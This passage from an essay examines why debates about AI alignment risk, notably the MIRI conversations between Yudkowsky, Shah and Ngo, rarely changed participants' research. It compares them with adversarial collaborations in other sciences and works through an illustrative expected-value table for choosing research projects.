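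On the other hand, an ordinary disagreement about AI is enough to keep someone on their existing course. Shah and Yudkowsky argued mostly about training and corrigibility, and Shah did not abandon his approach either. At the question session, one researcher rejected the suggestion that other people leave Yudkowsky to find the flaws in their proposals and then ignore the lesson. The researcher tried to break their own proposals, disagreed with Yudkowsky about what was wrong with them, and seldom asked him because they did not expect his answer to be useful. Someone can make that judgement about particular proposals without holding any special view of abstractions.

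### Understanding an opponent without joining them

Shah said at the question session that he wanted new models from the conversations, not a new probability of doom, which he thought mattered more to people comparing causes. He thought a new model that he actually believed would probably be worth more than the rest of his work in a year, and would affect his research for years. Believing Yudkowsky's model would have changed his research completely, because as Shah understood it, the model implied that this research was useless.

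However, he had not particularly expected to end up believing it. He thought there was some chance he would, and he expected to learn at least a few things he had not considered.

This makes the lack of dramatic changes much less surprising. Suppose each serious debate has a 3 percent chance (an invented figure) of converting a participant to a model that would overturn their research. If the new model is worth more than a year's work, spending a few days on the debate is worthwhile. But an observer would need to follow about 33 such participants to expect one conversion, and far fewer participants in the AI debates were arguing about their own agendas.

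The scholars who had completed adversarial collaborations also tended to understand the problem better afterwards but keep most of their original theory. Of the 29, 27 said they would do it again, although nine of those had reservations. It is hard to know whether people keep their views because they only wanted to understand, or say they only wanted to understand because they have learned that hardly anyone is persuaded. FRI's participants spent eight weeks looking for what would change their minds, and their views didn't shift much either.

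### The length of the record

At the question session, a reader noted that LessWrong listed the MIRI conversations at 198,846 words, and asked whether anyone planned to summarise them. Reading them takes about 14 hours at 240 words a minute. Bensinger, who edited the series, had written a very short overview and did not intend to do more. He hoped others would, and preferred partial but deep responses that gave the writer's own view over a complete but shallow summary.

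Some people read everything and still did not know what to do with it. One person who had just finished had no questions "except maybe 'now what?'" Another still did not see why Yudkowsky thought alignment research required a dangerously powerful search.

Cogitate's teams left a more usable record than a debate transcript. They released their recordings of brain activity, including the dataset that *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes, and another laboratory can analyse these without reading how the two sides negotiated the experiment. A reader of a transcript who doubts Soares's laser analogy can't change its assumptions and see how the conclusion changes. The MTAIR model might have allowed something like that, but its team never finished the quantitative part.

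The conversations' length probably reduced the number of outsiders they reached. The reviewer who regretted their strategy wished that someone had made the conversations more accessible. But length can't explain why the participants kept to their agendas, since they had been there. Byrnes didn't need the whole series either, because he wrote his post after the first instalment. The joint statement by the *AI 2027* team and its critics fits eleven points of agreement into a magazine article, and there is no more sign that it changed anyone's research.

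### Nobody had to act on the answer

No funder or research director seems to have said before any of the debates or maps which grants or projects would follow from each possible result. Open Philanthropy paid for FRI's collaboration, but that did not commit it to acting on the findings. The two sides also ended almost as far apart as they had begun, so it is unclear what the funder should have done.

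The reviewer who regretted their strategy thought money was a more direct obstacle to accepting Yudkowsky's arguments, because many people's jobs and funding depend on those arguments being false. The same suspicion applies to MIRI, whose donors presumably support it because they take the arguments seriously. The reviewer also argued that people who are convinced nobody knows how to solve the problem no longer have an obvious reason to think the world needs a field of alignment research, with its organisations and student groups, and that they have little else in common to organise around.

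When someone about to begin a doctorate asked Yudkowsky how a newcomer could make a difference, he said he had no such advice at the moment. Ngo or Shah could therefore have conceded the whole argument and still not have known what to work on. The reviewer wanted the next conversations to be between people who already accepted the pessimistic case, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, and to cover what to do about it.

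Other sciences provide no real test of this explanation. Robinson and colleagues hope that INTREPID will help researchers decide which theories deserve their time and resources, and none of the other projects comes closer to targeting research agendas. The Templeton World Charity Foundation is funding the experiments for INTREPID and four similar projects, but the published plan doesn't commit the foundation or anyone else to dropping a theory that does badly. Some evidence also counts against the explanation, because individual researchers often have some freedom to choose their work, and Shah said he would have changed his without any funder telling him to.

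### Work that makes sense either way

A researcher can learn a great deal from a debate and still be right to continue the same project if their beliefs don't change enough to make another one the better choice. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a researcher is choosing between building tools to inspect neural networks and developing a mathematical theory of ideal reasoning.

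| | Value if takeoff is gradual | Value if takeoff is sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection tools | 10 | 6 |
| Theory of reasoning | 3 | 9 |

If she thinks a gradual takeoff is 80 percent likely, the tools are worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 to her, and the theory is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2. Suppose a debate lowers her estimate to 50 percent, which would be an extraordinary success by the standards of FRI's study. The tools are still worth 8 and the theory only 6. She should switch to the theory only if her estimate falls below 30 percent.

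The researcher who listed his assumptions for the MTAIR team doubted that his probabilities mattered much to his choice of work, because few others were preparing for brain-like AI. Yudkowsky expected less than Shah did from the inspection tools Shah proposed, but he still wanted somebody to try them.

Kahneman described the same thing in his first adversarial collaboration, with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They were studying an effect in the perception of moving objects and disagreed about the role of attention. This made it hard to agree on a theory, but they kept designing experiments together, and most of them worked. This case and that of the working-memory researchers, whose most important question lay outside their dispute, suggest that people can often choose good projects without first settling which theory is right. Of all the explanations, this one and the shortage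 of tests of theories' central claims have the most support from other sciences.

For Shah and Yudkowsky, the cruxes did affect what they should work on. Shah's research would lose its point if Yudkowsky was right, and Yudkowsky had told Ngo what would make him switch to working on theorem provers. Both continued their existing work because the conversations had not changed their minds about the cruxes.
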